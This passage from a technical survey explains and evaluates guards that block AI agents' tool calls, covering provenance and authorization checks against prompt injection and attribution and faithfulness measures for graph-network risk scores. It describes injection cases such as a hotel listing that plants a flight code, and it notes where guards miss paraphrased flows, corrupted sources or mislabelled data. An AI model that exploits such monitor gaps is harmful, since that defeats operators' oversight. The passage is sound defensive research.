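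Even the path may not be the reason for the verdict, because PACE has a second check that compares the call's effects with what the user authorised. In the version Li and colleagues tested, this check can allow a call that the path check would have blocked. The explanation therefore has to come from the check that decided the verdict. The researchers also ran the checks separately on 1,167 cases. On the AgentDojo cases, the path check alone reduced successful attacks from 37.4% to zero, but also reduced task success from 76.8% to 13.6%, evidently because many harmless calls have a suspicious path behind them. With all the components running, task success was 67.2%.

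The complete system had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for the lowest, in 76 of 79 comparisons across eight full benchmarks and three models. It reduced task scores by at most 2.92 points. But in the smaller study, task success on the AgentDyn cases fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

### Comparing the session with a plan

FAVA and PACE look for a forbidden route through the session. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) instead compares the session with an authorization graph, a plan of what the user authorised. A language model draws up the initial plan from only the user's request and the list of available tools, so text planted in web pages, emails or other tool results can't influence it. Some tasks, such as replying to urgent emails, depend on what the agent finds. For these, the planner later receives the relevant tool result and adds steps, but only with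 tools that the initial plan listed for that purpose. A second graph records what the agent did.

The plan lists the expected tools in order and the allowed sources for each security-critical argument. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and a compromised hotel listing contains an instruction to use flight code EVIL-123. The plan allows flight codes only from the flight search results. EVIL-123 isn't in those results, so the guard blocks the booking, even though booking a flight was part of the task.

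With this design, the explanation contrasts what happened with what the plan allowed. The plan might require the email's recipient to come from the company directory. The explanation would then be "the address came from a web page, but only the directory may supply it". This guard doesn't consider confidentiality, so its explanation would differ from the one-rule guard's for the same email, and both could be faithful.

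Wang and colleagues tested the defence on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 629 attack scenarios, and on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o as the agent, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 40% to 1%, while task completion without attacks fell from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and task completion from 53% to 51%.

Only part of the comparison is exact. The guard blocks an unauthorised tool automatically once the agent has finished the planned steps. Before then, it uses a language model to decide whether an unexpected tool is a reasonable extra step. Removing this judgement raised attack success on AgentDojo to 21%, more than removing either of the other two layers. For arguments that should be exact copies, the guard first searches for the text in the permitted source, and uses a language model only if the search fails. An explanation should include which method found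 the mismatch, because an operator can repeat a text search but can't repeat a model's judgement in the same way.

Drawing up the initial plan without the session protects the plan from attackers, but the plan can still be wrong about what the user wants. If it omitted a legitimate source for the team's addresses, the guard would accurately report a mismatch with a faulty plan. The defence also fails if an attacker corrupts a permitted source, for example by putting a false address in the directory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit the steps added during the session to misuse the listed tools.

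### Where exactness ends

Zhang and colleagues guarantee that FAVA's solver never approves a flow that the policy forbids, but they limit this guarantee to the "formal abstraction", meaning the graph and the policy as the solver receives them. It doesn't cover whether the language model assigned the right labels, whether the graph contains every flow, or whether the policy's translation is correct. The guarantee also assumes that every action with security consequences passes through the guard and has no effects beyond those the guard approved.

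Wrong labels caused many of FAVA's errors. In one case, a user asked the agent to format an apology that quoted an offensive remark. The language model labelled the quotation as new harmful content, and FAVA blocked the message. Similarly, if a model had labelled a public report confidential, the solver would produce the same witness for the email, with only the starting label wrong. The explanation should therefore show whether the label came from the document's owner or from a model.

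A solver also can't find a path through a flow that the log never recorded. PACE recognises copied text and several encodings of it, but not paraphrases such as summaries. If the agent's own model wrote the summary, the edge from the report could be missing, and the solver would then not find the witness. PACE might still stop the email because the user authorised only the project team as recipients. The explanation would then be about the recipient, which wouldn't show that no confidential data was involved. Li and colleagues list other gaps, including data that a tool reads without declaring it and outside calls that it makes internally.

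Exact reasons can also come from a mistaken or incomplete policy. Two of LeanGuard's 45 rules for τ²-bench are stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 164 of the stopped calls failed only those rules. Citing the rule would explain such a block faithfully, but the agent had done nothing that the original policy prohibits. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a suite of prompt-injection attacks, with a policy that granted no permission to change records. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the medical tasks, the guard refused to register patients, and most later calls then failed because the patient didn't exist. That reason was accurate, but an operator who read only the later denials would look for a missing patient instead of the earlier refusal that caused them.

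Translating a policy into formal rules can introduce errors. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) use one language model to translate a company manual into rules and another to write test sessions, then revise the rules until they agree with the sessions or the process reaches a limit. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove that the rules capture the manual, and cite research showing that even experts find such translation difficult. If an explanation quotes the manual's sentence beside the rule, the operator may notice a bad translation.

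Few operators could read the formal rule or a proof about it. With LeanGuard, they would probably rely on the hint, which is the unverified part of the denial. A safer approach is to write a plain sentence for each rule in advance, have one person review it alongside the rule, and let the system fill in only the names and values from the record. The evaluations of LeanGuard, FAVA, PACE and the dual-graph defence measured blocked attacks and completed tasks, but none tested whether a person could understand why a call was blocked.

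## Explaining a block made by a score over a graph

When a guard computes its score by adding fixed weights, as the scorer by Yu and colleagues does, the weights it added are also the explanation. A graph neural network outputs only the total, so the breakdown has to be worked out afterwards, and different methods can give different breakdowns of the same score.

### A score with a built-in breakdown

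Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a risk score for the AI agents that a bank runs. It rates a whole agent instead of a single tool call, but it shows what an exact breakdown offers and where it runs out. The score is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, the harm a wrong output could do, on a scale from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is the sum of the weights of the tools the agent can use, capped at 20. Each weight ranges from 0.5 for a tool that only reads internal data to 5 for one with irreversible effects, such as a wire transfer.

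An agent that executes trades has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13. The first term contributes 30 points and the tool term 5.2, for a total of 35.2. Another agent, which values collateral, gets 12.6 points from the first term and 3.2 from its tools, for a total of 15.8. The tools contribute only a fifth of this score, but without them the agent would fall below the middle risk tier's cut-off of 15.2 and into the lowest tier.

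The breakdown is exact only down to these two terms. The formula multiplies impact by autonomy, so there is no single correct way to divide the 30 points between them. The tool score is capped, so removing tools does not always lower it. One agent has 60 read-only tools, which would add up to 30 without the cap, and removing any 20 of them would leave its score unchanged.

The system blocks an agent if that agent depends, directly or through other agents, on one that has failed a validation test, regardless of its risk score. In a simulation with 17 agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj made the trading agent fail, and the system blocked the six agents downstream of it. One of those six, which retrieves internal data, had a risk score of 3.2, while an agent that makes credit decisions scored 33.8 and kept running. A faithful explanation for any of the six would therefore give the path from the failed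 agent, and "blocked because of a high risk score" would be unfaithful.

It's easy to get such a path wrong when writing it out by hand. Narayanan and Nagaraj write that a report-formatting agent was blocked because of a path through the document-classification agent and then the limit-breach agent, but their table shows no link between those two. In the table, the path runs from the trading agent to the position-limit monitor, then to the limit-breach agent, and then to the report-formatting agent.

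### Why a graph neural network has no ready breakdown

A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node in the session graph, which might describe the tool, its permissions and the text involved. It then updates the lists in rounds, a process called message passing. In each round, every node receives its neighbours' current lists, adds them to its own and puts the sum through a learned transformation. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, use a common form of the sum:

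a(v) = (1 + ε) × h(v) + the sum of h(u) over all neighbours u

Here h(v) is the node's own list, h(u) is a neighbour's list, and ε adjusts how much the node's own list counts. After the last round, the network combines the nodes' lists into one and converts it into a score.

In the email example, the report is linked to the summary, and the summary and the web page are both linked to the email. In the first round, the email's node receives numbers from the summary and the web page. In the second, it also receives information about the report, which the summary's node picked up in the first round. The network can therefore connect the outgoing email with a confidential document two steps away. *GRAD* (2026) describes a guard of this type, which scores a proposed action after three rounds of message passing. The agent then either carries out the action or makes a new plan.

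The network's score can't generally be separated into a contribution from each input, as a sum could, because some of the learned transformations aren't sums. Suppose one step computes max(0, x + y − 1), where x is 1 if the body contains confidential text and y is 1 if the recipient is outside the company. The result is 1 when both are true, and removing either input makes it 0, so no part of the result belongs to just one of them. A guard needs steps like this to detect harmful combinations, and a trained network can contain thousands.

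Some networks also divide a node's incoming messages by a measure of how many neighbours it has. A message's effect then depends on the other messages, and adding a harmless node can lower the score.

### Dividing one score in two ways

The email shows how much this matters, even with an invented guard that is far simpler than a real network. The guard gives a risk value to each of three inputs:

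- **a**, the text from the confidential report: 0.9
- **b**, the address from the web page: 0.9
- **c**, the user's request: 0.3

The score is the mean of the three, 0.7. The guard blocks anything above 0.5, so it blocks the email.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to divide a total among its contributors. The method starts with no inputs, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order, and each input's share is its average change. The shares add up to the difference between the full score and the score with no inputs.

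This requires a score for incomplete sets of inputs, and there are at least two reasonable ways to define one. An absent input could count as zero, so the guard still divides by three. Or the guard could drop it and take the mean of the inputs that remain, with a score of 0 if there are none. The table shows what happens when the user's request arrives:

| Position of the request | Change if absent inputs count as zero | Change if absent inputs are dropped |
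|---|---|---|
| First (2 orders) | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Second (2 orders) | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Last (2 orders) | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Average, which is its Shapley share | +0.10 | −0.067 |

The report text and the address get 0.30 each under the first definition and 0.383 each under the second. Each set of shares adds up to 0.7.

The request's contribution changes sign because the two definitions compare it with different things. If absent inputs count as zero, the request replaces a zero with 0.3, which can only raise the mean. If absent inputs are dropped, the request joins inputs with a value of 0.9 and lowers their mean, unless it is added first. In that case it raises the score, but only because an empty session is scored at 0. An operator could therefore read that the user's request made the email look riskier or safer, depending on the definition, and both calculations would be correct.

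How absent inputs are treated also affects what would lift the block. If they count as zero, removing either the report text or the address lowers the score to 0.4 and the email passes, so each is necessary for the block. If they are dropped, removing either one leaves a score of 0.6, and the guard still blocks the email. The block is then overdetermined, and is lifted only by removing both, which lowers the score to 0.3.

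The best definition is the one that matches how the guard would treat a real session without that input. If the agent had never opened the web page, a session graph would have no node for it, which favours dropping the input. A guard with a fixed slot for each input might instead fill the empty slot with zero. If the operator wants to know what would happen with a team address, the address should be replaced, not removed. If a team address had a risk value of 0.1, the score would be 0.433 and the email would pass. As with necessity, the explanation has to state which comparison it used.

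### Finding the part of the graph that mattered

A list of shares for every node and edge would be too long for most operators to use. Several methods instead search for a small explanation subgraph.

*GNNExplainer* (2019) looks for the subgraph that carries the most information about the network's prediction. Checking every subgraph is impractical, because a session with only 30 edges has more than a billion. Instead, the method learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each edge, which controls how much of the edge's message gets through. It gradually adjusts these values so that the network still makes the same prediction. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains that extra penalties keep the number of edges small and push each value towards 0 or 1. The edges with the highest values become the explanation.

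This procedure looks for sufficient evidence, so it can leave out half of the explanation when a block is overdetermined. In the example where absent inputs are dropped, the report text and the address each score 0.9 alone. A method designed to give small explanations may keep one and discard the other. An operator who sees only the address wouldn't learn that the report text was enough by itself to cause a block.

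The penalties tend to produce a connected subgraph, but *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) warns that the top edges may not form a connected piece that includes the node being explained. For the email, the method might select the edge from the report to the summary but omit the one from the summary to the email, so the operator would see a subgraph that doesn't connect to the blocked call.

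GNNExplainer works out an explanation from scratch for every graph. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, PGExplainer trains a second model on many graphs to predict which edges matter, then applies it to new graphs. This is faster, but the second model may explain an unusual block as if it were a typical one.

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) introduces SubgraphX, which rates whole subgraphs instead of separate edges. It finds candidates with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many ways of cutting down the graph and focuses more on those that have worked well so far. Each candidate's rating is an approximate Shapley value, with the subgraph treated as a single contributor. To save time, the calculation includes only interactions with nodes close enough to exchange messages with the subgraph.

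Rating edges in groups can reveal combined effects that testing them one at a time can miss. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nitro group in a molecule, which contributes much more as a whole than the sum of its bonds' separate contributions. The email has the same pattern if absent inputs are dropped. Removing either the report text or the address alone lowers the score by only 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 0.4.

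Their method, SeeExplainer, first divides the graph into clusters around the nodes with the most connections. It then removes each cluster as a unit, along with each edge between clusters, and keeps those whose removal lowers the score by more than the average for a single edge. This avoids searching through all combinations. However, the clusters depend only on the shape of the graph, so they could split two pieces of evidence that act together but are far apart in the session. Chen and colleagues tested the method on molecules, proteins and networks of film actors, where related parts may be closer together than in a session graph.

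### Using gradients to divide the score

The methods so far remove or weaken parts of the graph. Another approach uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when an input changes slightly. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) notes that plain gradients are often noisy and suffer from saturation. If several strong signals have already pushed a score close to its maximum, a small change to any one of them barely changes the score, so they all appear unimportant.

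Integrated gradients reduce this problem by moving in a straight line from a baseline, such as a graph in which every feature is zero, to the real graph. The method averages each input's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by how much that input changed. The resulting shares add up to the difference between the real graph's score and the baseline's score.

This method can divide the 30 points that impact and autonomy together contribute to the trading agent's risk score. If both ratings start from a baseline of zero, autonomy averages 2.5 as it rises to 5, so impact's share is 0.6 × 10 × 2.5 = 15. Impact averages 5 as it rises to 10, so autonomy's share is 0.6 × 5 × 5 = 15. But neither scale includes zero. If the baseline is 1 for both, the lowest possible rating, impact gets 16.2 points and autonomy gets 13.2, and the remaining 0.6 is the baseline's own score. As with the Shapley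 shares, the division depends on the baseline used for comparison.

An ordinary graph neural network has no simple formula for the average gradient, so software estimates it from points along the line. With too few points, the shares don't add up correctly. Feng and colleagues' framework, APEX, removes this error by using a network called PolyGIN, which contains only sums, multiplication by learned weights, and squares. The score is therefore a polynomial in the input features.

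For example, the gradient of the trading agent's score changes at a constant rate along the line, so measuring it once, at the halfway point, gives the exact average. Polynomials of higher degree need more points, but the number is known in advance. Each block of PolyGIN can at most double the polynomial's degree, so four blocks give a degree of at most 16, and the gradient has a degree of at most 15. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule, uses m points to give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree 2m − 1, so eight points are enough. In tests, the shares added up correctly to within rounding error.

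The change had little effect on accuracy. On five datasets of molecules, text and artificial graphs, PolyGIN was less than one percentage point behind a standard network on four and slightly ahead on the fifth. None of the datasets contained agent sessions.

Developers can't simply apply APEX to an existing guard. The one in *GRAD*, for example, uses attention, which breaks the polynomial form that APEX requires, so they would have to replace those parts and retrain it. The guarantee also covers only the network's raw score, called a logit, and not the probability calculated from it. If the guard chooses between allowing and blocking, its designer can explain the difference between the two logits instead, because that difference is also a polynomial and determines the probability. The designer would then convert the threshold to the same scale. The designer must also choose a suitable baseline.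 No agent would send an email whose features are all zero, so even an exact comparison with one may not answer the operator's question.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need:

| Method | Work required for one block |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | A score for every subset of inputs, a number that doubles with each added input |
| GNNExplainer | A new optimisation with many runs of the network |
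| PGExplainer | One run of the second model, which needs retraining if the guard changes |
| SubgraphX | Many runs of the network for each candidate subgraph |
| Integrated gradients | One gradient calculation for each point, with 50 points in the tests by Feng and colleagues |
| APEX | Eight gradient calculations for a network with four blocks |

A guard has to score every call quickly, but the system needs an explanation only when the guard blocks one. A delay of several seconds matters little if the email is already waiting for a person to review it, so speed is a weak reason to choose a less accurate explanation method.

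### When the score covers a sequence

Some guards keep a running summary of the session instead of a graph. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that stores the session in a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the guard updates at every step. When the agent proposes a call, the guard predicts the resulting state and calculates two scores from it. The immediate-hazard score estimates whether this call would cause harm. The prefix-risk score estimates whether the session is heading towards harm, and Lin and colleagues trained it to rise up to three steps before a hazardous action.

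The guard smooths the prefix-risk score in two ways, with a moving average and with the mean of the last few steps. It then combines both results with the immediate-hazard score into a fused score, which is high if any of the three is high. The verdict follows from two thresholds:

- If the immediate-hazard score reaches its threshold, the guard blocks the call.
- Otherwise, if the fused score reaches a separate threshold, the guard holds the call.
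- If neither happens, the call goes ahead.

A faithful explanation of a block therefore has to rest on the immediate-hazard score, and the session's accumulated risk affects a block only through the recurrent state. For a hold, the explanation can report how much each part contributed to the fused score. It can also break down the smoothing exactly, because the moving average is a weighted sum. If the average gives half its weight to the current call, the previous call gets a quarter and the one before that an eighth. An operator can use this breakdown to see which steps raised the average.

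An example from the paper shows why these details matter. An agent has to update a software package with a known vulnerability. It reads three files, runs four searches, then proposes a web request to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The fused score rises to 0.341 early in the session, falls to 0.007 just before the request, and jumps to 0.921 at the request, and the guard holds the request. Lin and colleagues present this as a case of risk accumulating over a long session.

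But the fused score can't be lower than any of its weighted parts, so those parts were all 0.007 or less just before the request. Almost all of the jump must have come from the request's own scores. "Risk built up over several steps" would be a misleading explanation of this hold, particularly to a developer who sees the request as routine.

The earlier steps may still have affected the score through the recurrent state. The same request might have scored much lower if the agent hadn't read the vulnerability report, for example. But the state mixes all the earlier steps, so we can't tell from its numbers which ones had an effect. Lin and colleagues show that history matters in general. When they removed the recurrent state, the share of safe sessions that the guard wrongly interrupted rose from 9.8% to 73.7% on one benchmark. That result is an average over many sessions, so it doesn't identify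 which step led to a particular verdict.

*DreamGuard* includes no method for finding that step. A tester could delete one earlier step at a time, rebuild the state and score the same request again. Part of the state is random, so the tester would need to use the same random numbers in each run or average over many runs. Otherwise, a change in the score might come from the randomness and not from deleting the step.

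### Putting a graph score into words

A designer might give the score to a language model and ask it to write the explanation. The language model can read the session, so it could object if the score looked wrong. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, June 2026) tested whether language models use this kind of judgement. In the study, agents had to choose a subject for each research paper and could consult a graph neural network that sorted the papers into 40 subjects.

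Agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the same answer as the network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. Without the network, the model gave the same answer as it did with the network in only 17% to 37% of cases. The agents could also request a score that indicated when the network was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases they called the tool once and read only the label.

This deference made the agents less accurate. Among papers whose neighbours in the citation graph mostly had the same subject, the network and the agents were both right 71% of the time, while an agent that could look up the neighbours' subjects instead was right 81% of the time. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 agreed with the network more often. The version with 1.5 billion parameters agreed about 60% of the time, and the versions with 3 and 7 billion agreed 97% to 98% of the time.

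The result was weaker in other model families. Agents based on Mistral-7B agreed with the network 53% of the time and those based on OLMo-2-7B 60%, and both were less accurate than the network alone. Wang and Vemuri also instructed every agent to consult its tools before answering, which may have encouraged deference. They didn't test models with more than 7 billion parameters and measured only the chosen labels, so their study doesn't show how often a language model would write a false explanation for a guard's score.

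It does give a reason not to count the language model's agreement as confirmation that a block was right. A model that accepts the score and then reads the session for a justification could easily write that the web page contained a malicious instruction, even if the graph network had responded only to the confidential text. The safer order is to calculate the breakdown first and give the language model nothing else to explain. For the email, with absent inputs dropped, the message could be:

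> The confidential text and the web address raised the risk score by equal amounts. The user's request lowered it slightly. Removing only the text or only the address would not lift the block.

A fixed template could produce the same message. If a language model writes the message, a program can check that every input it mentions appears in the breakdown and that it states the direction of each effect correctly.

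## Measuring whether a graph explanation matches the score

A program can check that a message agrees with the breakdown behind it, but the breakdown may be wrong about the guard. Testing the breakdown requires changing the parts of the session that the explanation points to, running the guard again and comparing the scores. Researchers developed these tests mostly on molecules, social networks and artificial graphs, and nobody appears to have published results for a guard that checks tool calls.

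### The basic measures

Two extra runs of the guard provide most of the evidence. One leaves out whatever the explanation cites, and the other leaves out everything else:

- necessity drop = score of the full session − score without the cited evidence
- sufficiency gap = score of the full session − score with only the cited evidence

A good explanation has a large drop and a gap close to zero. The invented guard averages three scores, which are 0.9 for the report text, 0.9 for the web address and 0.3 for the user's request. It blocks the email because the average, 0.7, is above 0.5. Suppose an explanation cites only the report text, and absent inputs count as zero. Removing the text lowers the score to 0.4, a drop of 0.3, and the email passes. Keeping only the text gives a score of 0.3, so the gap is 0.4. An explanation that cites both the text and the address is better because its drop is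 0.6 and its gap is 0.1.

Both measures favour long explanations. Citing all three inputs gives a drop of 0.7 and a gap of 0, but does not show the operator which ones mattered. Testers therefore also report sparsity, which is 1 minus the share of inputs that the explanation cites. It is 0.67 for one input out of three, 0.33 for two and 0 for all three. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) leaves sparsity out of its evaluation framework because a short explanation may omit something important. That is a good reason not to reward shortness for its own sake, but testers still need to report size beside the other figures, because otherwise an explanation that cites every input will always score best.

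The characterization score combines the drop and the gap into one number, their harmonic mean after subtracting the gap from 1:

characterization = 2 × drop × (1 − gap) / (drop + 1 − gap)

A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. The report text alone gets 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.40, and the text and address together get 0.72. The formula requires scores between 0 and 1, so it doesn't work on a network's raw output.

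Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, subtract the gap from the drop instead. The full session's score cancels out, leaving the score with only the cited evidence minus the score without it. One of the networks they tested, PGIB, learns typical patterns for each class and weights them by importance. On a dataset of molecules, with half the patterns cited, the difference was −21.87 percentage points, which means the half that the explanation left out supported the correct class better than the half it cited.

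A further measure, unfaithfulness, compares the probabilities of all the possible verdicts. If P is the probability of a verdict for the full session and Q is its probability with only the cited evidence, then:

KL = the sum over verdicts of P × ln(P / Q)

unfaithfulness = 1 − e^(−KL)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Unfaithfulness is 0 if the two sets are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. If the toy score is the probability of a block, then with the report text alone, the chance of a block falls from 70% to 30%, and unfaithfulness is 0.29. With the text and address together, it is 0.02. When there are only two verdicts, unfaithfulness is another way to measure the gap between the two block probabilities. It is more useful for a guard that can allow, hold or block, because the cited evidence might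 reproduce the probability of a block but change the balance between allow and hold.

### Every explanation of one email

The table lists every possible explanation under both ways of treating an absent input: setting its message to zero, or deleting its edge and averaging the remaining messages. The report text and the address have the same value, so "text" stands for either one when an explanation cites only one of them.

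| Cited evidence | Removal | Score without it | Drop | Score with only it | Gap | Characterization | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Zeroed | 0.4, passes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Text | Deleted | 0.6, blocked | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Request | Zeroed | 0.6, blocked | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Request | Deleted | 0.9, blocked | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | None | 0.29 |
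| Text and address | Zeroed | 0.1, passes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Text and address | Deleted | 0.3, passes | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Text and request | Zeroed | 0.3, passes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Text and request | Deleted | 0.9, blocked | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | None | 0.02 |
| All three | Either | 0, passes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |

The characterization column ignores the sign of the gap, and has no value where the drop is negative.

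The statement "the email would have passed without the report text" is true if the tester zeroes the text's message and false if the tester deletes its edge.

With only the report text and its edge intact, the guard scores 0.9, which is higher than its score for the full session, so the gap is negative. Liu and colleagues treat a lower gap as better and keep the sign, so under their formula −0.2 would rank above a perfect match of 0. It's better to report the sign but judge the gap by its absolute value.

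They also measure the probability of the correct class, which suits their purpose but doesn't help explain a mistaken block. If the guard blocked an email it should have allowed, this measurement would show which evidence supported allowing it, but the operator needs to know which evidence supported the block. The tester should therefore measure the score for the verdict the guard gave.

### The same name for opposite measures

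Many papers report these quantities as "fidelity plus" and "fidelity minus", but they don't all use the names the same way. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, and Liu and colleagues use fidelity plus for necessity, the drop in the score when the tester removes the cited evidence. But Proszewska and Siddharth describe it as "also called sufficiency". A value of 0.1 is poor if it is a drop and good if it is a gap, so the name and the number aren't enough to judge an explanation. A report should say in words what the tester removed and whether a high value is good.

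### Two meanings of removing an edge

The difference between zeroing and deleting also affects real graph neural networks, and Di Mauro and colleagues worked out when it matters. Suppose a node receives three messages, each with a weight of one third, and a tester wants to remove two of them. Structural deletion takes the two edges out of the graph and recalculates the weights, so the remaining message gets a weight of 1. Message suppression sets the two messages to zero without recalculating the weights, so the remaining message still has a weight of one third.

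Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two kinds of removal give identical results if three conditions hold. In every layer of the network, adding a message of zero must not change the combined result, and the weight on each message must not depend on which other edges exist. The final score must depend only on the nodes' final states.

The network GIN meets both conditions because it adds up messages with fixed weights. GCN breaks the second condition because it scales each message by the number of neighbours. GATv2 also breaks it, because it uses attention weights that must sum to 1 at each node. Taking a mean breaks the first condition because a zero still counts toward the number the network divides by, which is why the toy guard gives two answers. On a small graph with untrained networks, the largest difference between the two removals was 0 for GIN, 0.410 for a network that takes means,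 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. The guard in *GRAD* uses attention, so a tester would have to expect the same problem.

Explanation methods also remove or weaken edges when they decide which ones matter, so the choice between structural deletion and message suppression arises both in ranking edges and in testing the ranking. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore tested every combination. They used integrated gradients to build one ranking of edges by structural deletion and another by message suppression. Then they tested each ranking with both kinds of removal, taking out the top 10% of edges, then 20%, and so on up to 50%. They measured the result as the area under the curve of the drop in score, so a larger area means that the removals had more effect.

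They ran this on nine datasets: four artificial, four of molecules and one of Reddit discussions. For each of the 22 combinations of dataset and network type, they trained 40 models, using ten random starts at each of four depths, and explained up to 50 graphs per model. Nine combinations used GIN and served as controls, and in all nine the two removals agreed to within 0.00001, as expected from the proof. They excluded two of the other 13 because the networks had barely learned their task, which left 11 to analyse.

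In 10 of those 11, the comparison between the two rankings depended on how the tester removed the edges. In nine, each ranking had the larger area under the kind of removal that had built it. Three of the GCN results show the range:

| Dataset | Lead of the deletion-built ranking when tested by deletion | Lead of the suppression-built ranking when tested by suppression | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
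| Synth-Dist | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

A sum of zero would mean that the comparison came out the same under both tests. For BA-MultiShapes, each ranking clearly wins when the test uses the same kind of removal that built it. For Synth-Dist, the suppression-built ranking wins both tests, but by much more when the test uses suppression. BA-2Motifs is the only exception among the 11, because its sum can't be distinguished from zero. Comparing two explanation methods with only one kind of removal may therefore favor a method just because it uses the same kind.

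Other choices changed the results too. When Di Mauro and colleagues measured the predicted class's probability instead of its raw score, the comparison again depended on the removal in 10 of the 11 combinations, but not the same 10. When they removed links in both directions at once instead of one direction at a time, the comparison depended on the removal in all 11.

They also tested GNNExplainer, whose usual software suppresses messages. They kept each of its rankings fixed and changed only the test, using either suppression or deletion. The raw-score results differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations. Suppression gave the larger area in five of those, and deletion in two. This part of the work was exploratory, and rerunning GNNExplainer on the same graph often produced a quite different ranking.

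Di Mauro and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of removal that fits the question, and testing both if the question doesn't determine which to use. They don't claim that either kind is correct, or that a larger area means a better explanation. All their tasks involved classifying whole graphs, and the three GATv2 combinations all used molecules, so the proportions may be different for session graphs.

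In the email example, deletion fits an operator who asks what would have happened if the agent had never opened the web page. A developer may instead want to know whether the network used the content of the page's message or only reacted to the number of sources. Suppression fits that question because it removes the content without changing the number of sources.

### Sessions unlike any the guard has seen

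Removing most of a session can leave an input that never occurred in the guard's training data, such as a summary without a source or an email without a body. The score may then change because the input is strange rather than because the missing evidence mattered. Message suppression has the same problem because it can put the network into internal states that never occurred during training.

Proszewska and Siddharth list 16 earlier works that tested graph explanations for sufficiency, and 14 of them did not account for this problem.

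Di Mauro and colleagues summarise three remedies. GInX-Eval retrains the network on the altered graphs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity randomise the removals or fine-tune the network for the test. Retraining has a drawback for anyone explaining a particular block, because the retrained network is no longer the guard that blocked the email. Retraining can show that the cited evidence carries useful information, but the deployed guard may not have used it.

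Proszewska and Siddharth sample many partial sessions without changing the network. To measure sufficiency, they count how often the verdict stays the same in sessions that contain the cited evidence. To measure necessity, they count how often the verdict changes in sessions that lack it. Many of these sessions are closer to the original than a session containing only the cited evidence would be.

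The toy guard is small enough to check every case. If removal means deletion, the guard blocks all four sessions that contain the report text, so the text's sufficiency is 1. Two of the four sessions without the text pass, so its necessity is 0.5. If removal means zeroing, sufficiency is 0.5 and necessity is 1. Sampling helps with unfamiliar inputs, but the tester still has to choose what removal means.

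With tool calls, the tester can often avoid strange inputs by replacing the evidence instead of removing it. For example, a session looks like normal work when the replacement is a team address or a public summary.

### When the measures disagree

In the deletion rows for the toy guard, two measures of the same explanation conflict. The report text and the user's request together have an unfaithfulness of 0.02, the lowest of any explanation that doesn't cite every input, because those two inputs alone score 0.6, close to the original 0.7. But removing them raises the score to 0.9, so their presence had lowered the score.

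This isn't limited to small examples. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing measures of faithfulness are not interchangeable, and that an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. Di Mauro and colleagues found an example when they compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX on a dataset of molecules, using explanations of equal size. Removing GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted class 7.24 percentage points more often than removing SubgraphX's, but there was no clear difference in how far the raw score fell.

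Averaging the measures would hide such conflicts. It makes more sense to pick the measure that fits the decision and report the others beside it. For example, an operator thinking of correcting the address and resending the email needs to know whether the verdict would change, while a developer adjusting a weight needs to know how much the score would change.

Some researchers compare the explanation with a known answer instead of removing parts of the graph. In one artificial dataset, a planted shape determines each graph's class, so the explanation can be scored by its overlap with that shape. Proszewska and Siddharth found that a GIN classified 99.6% of these graphs correctly, but the overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, was only 0.50 with the best of three explanation methods and 0.25 with GNNExplainer. These scores can't show whether the explanation methods missed what the network used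 or the network needed only part of the shape.

An overlap with a planted injection would likewise show only that a guard's explanation is plausible.

### Explanations that pass the tests without explaining

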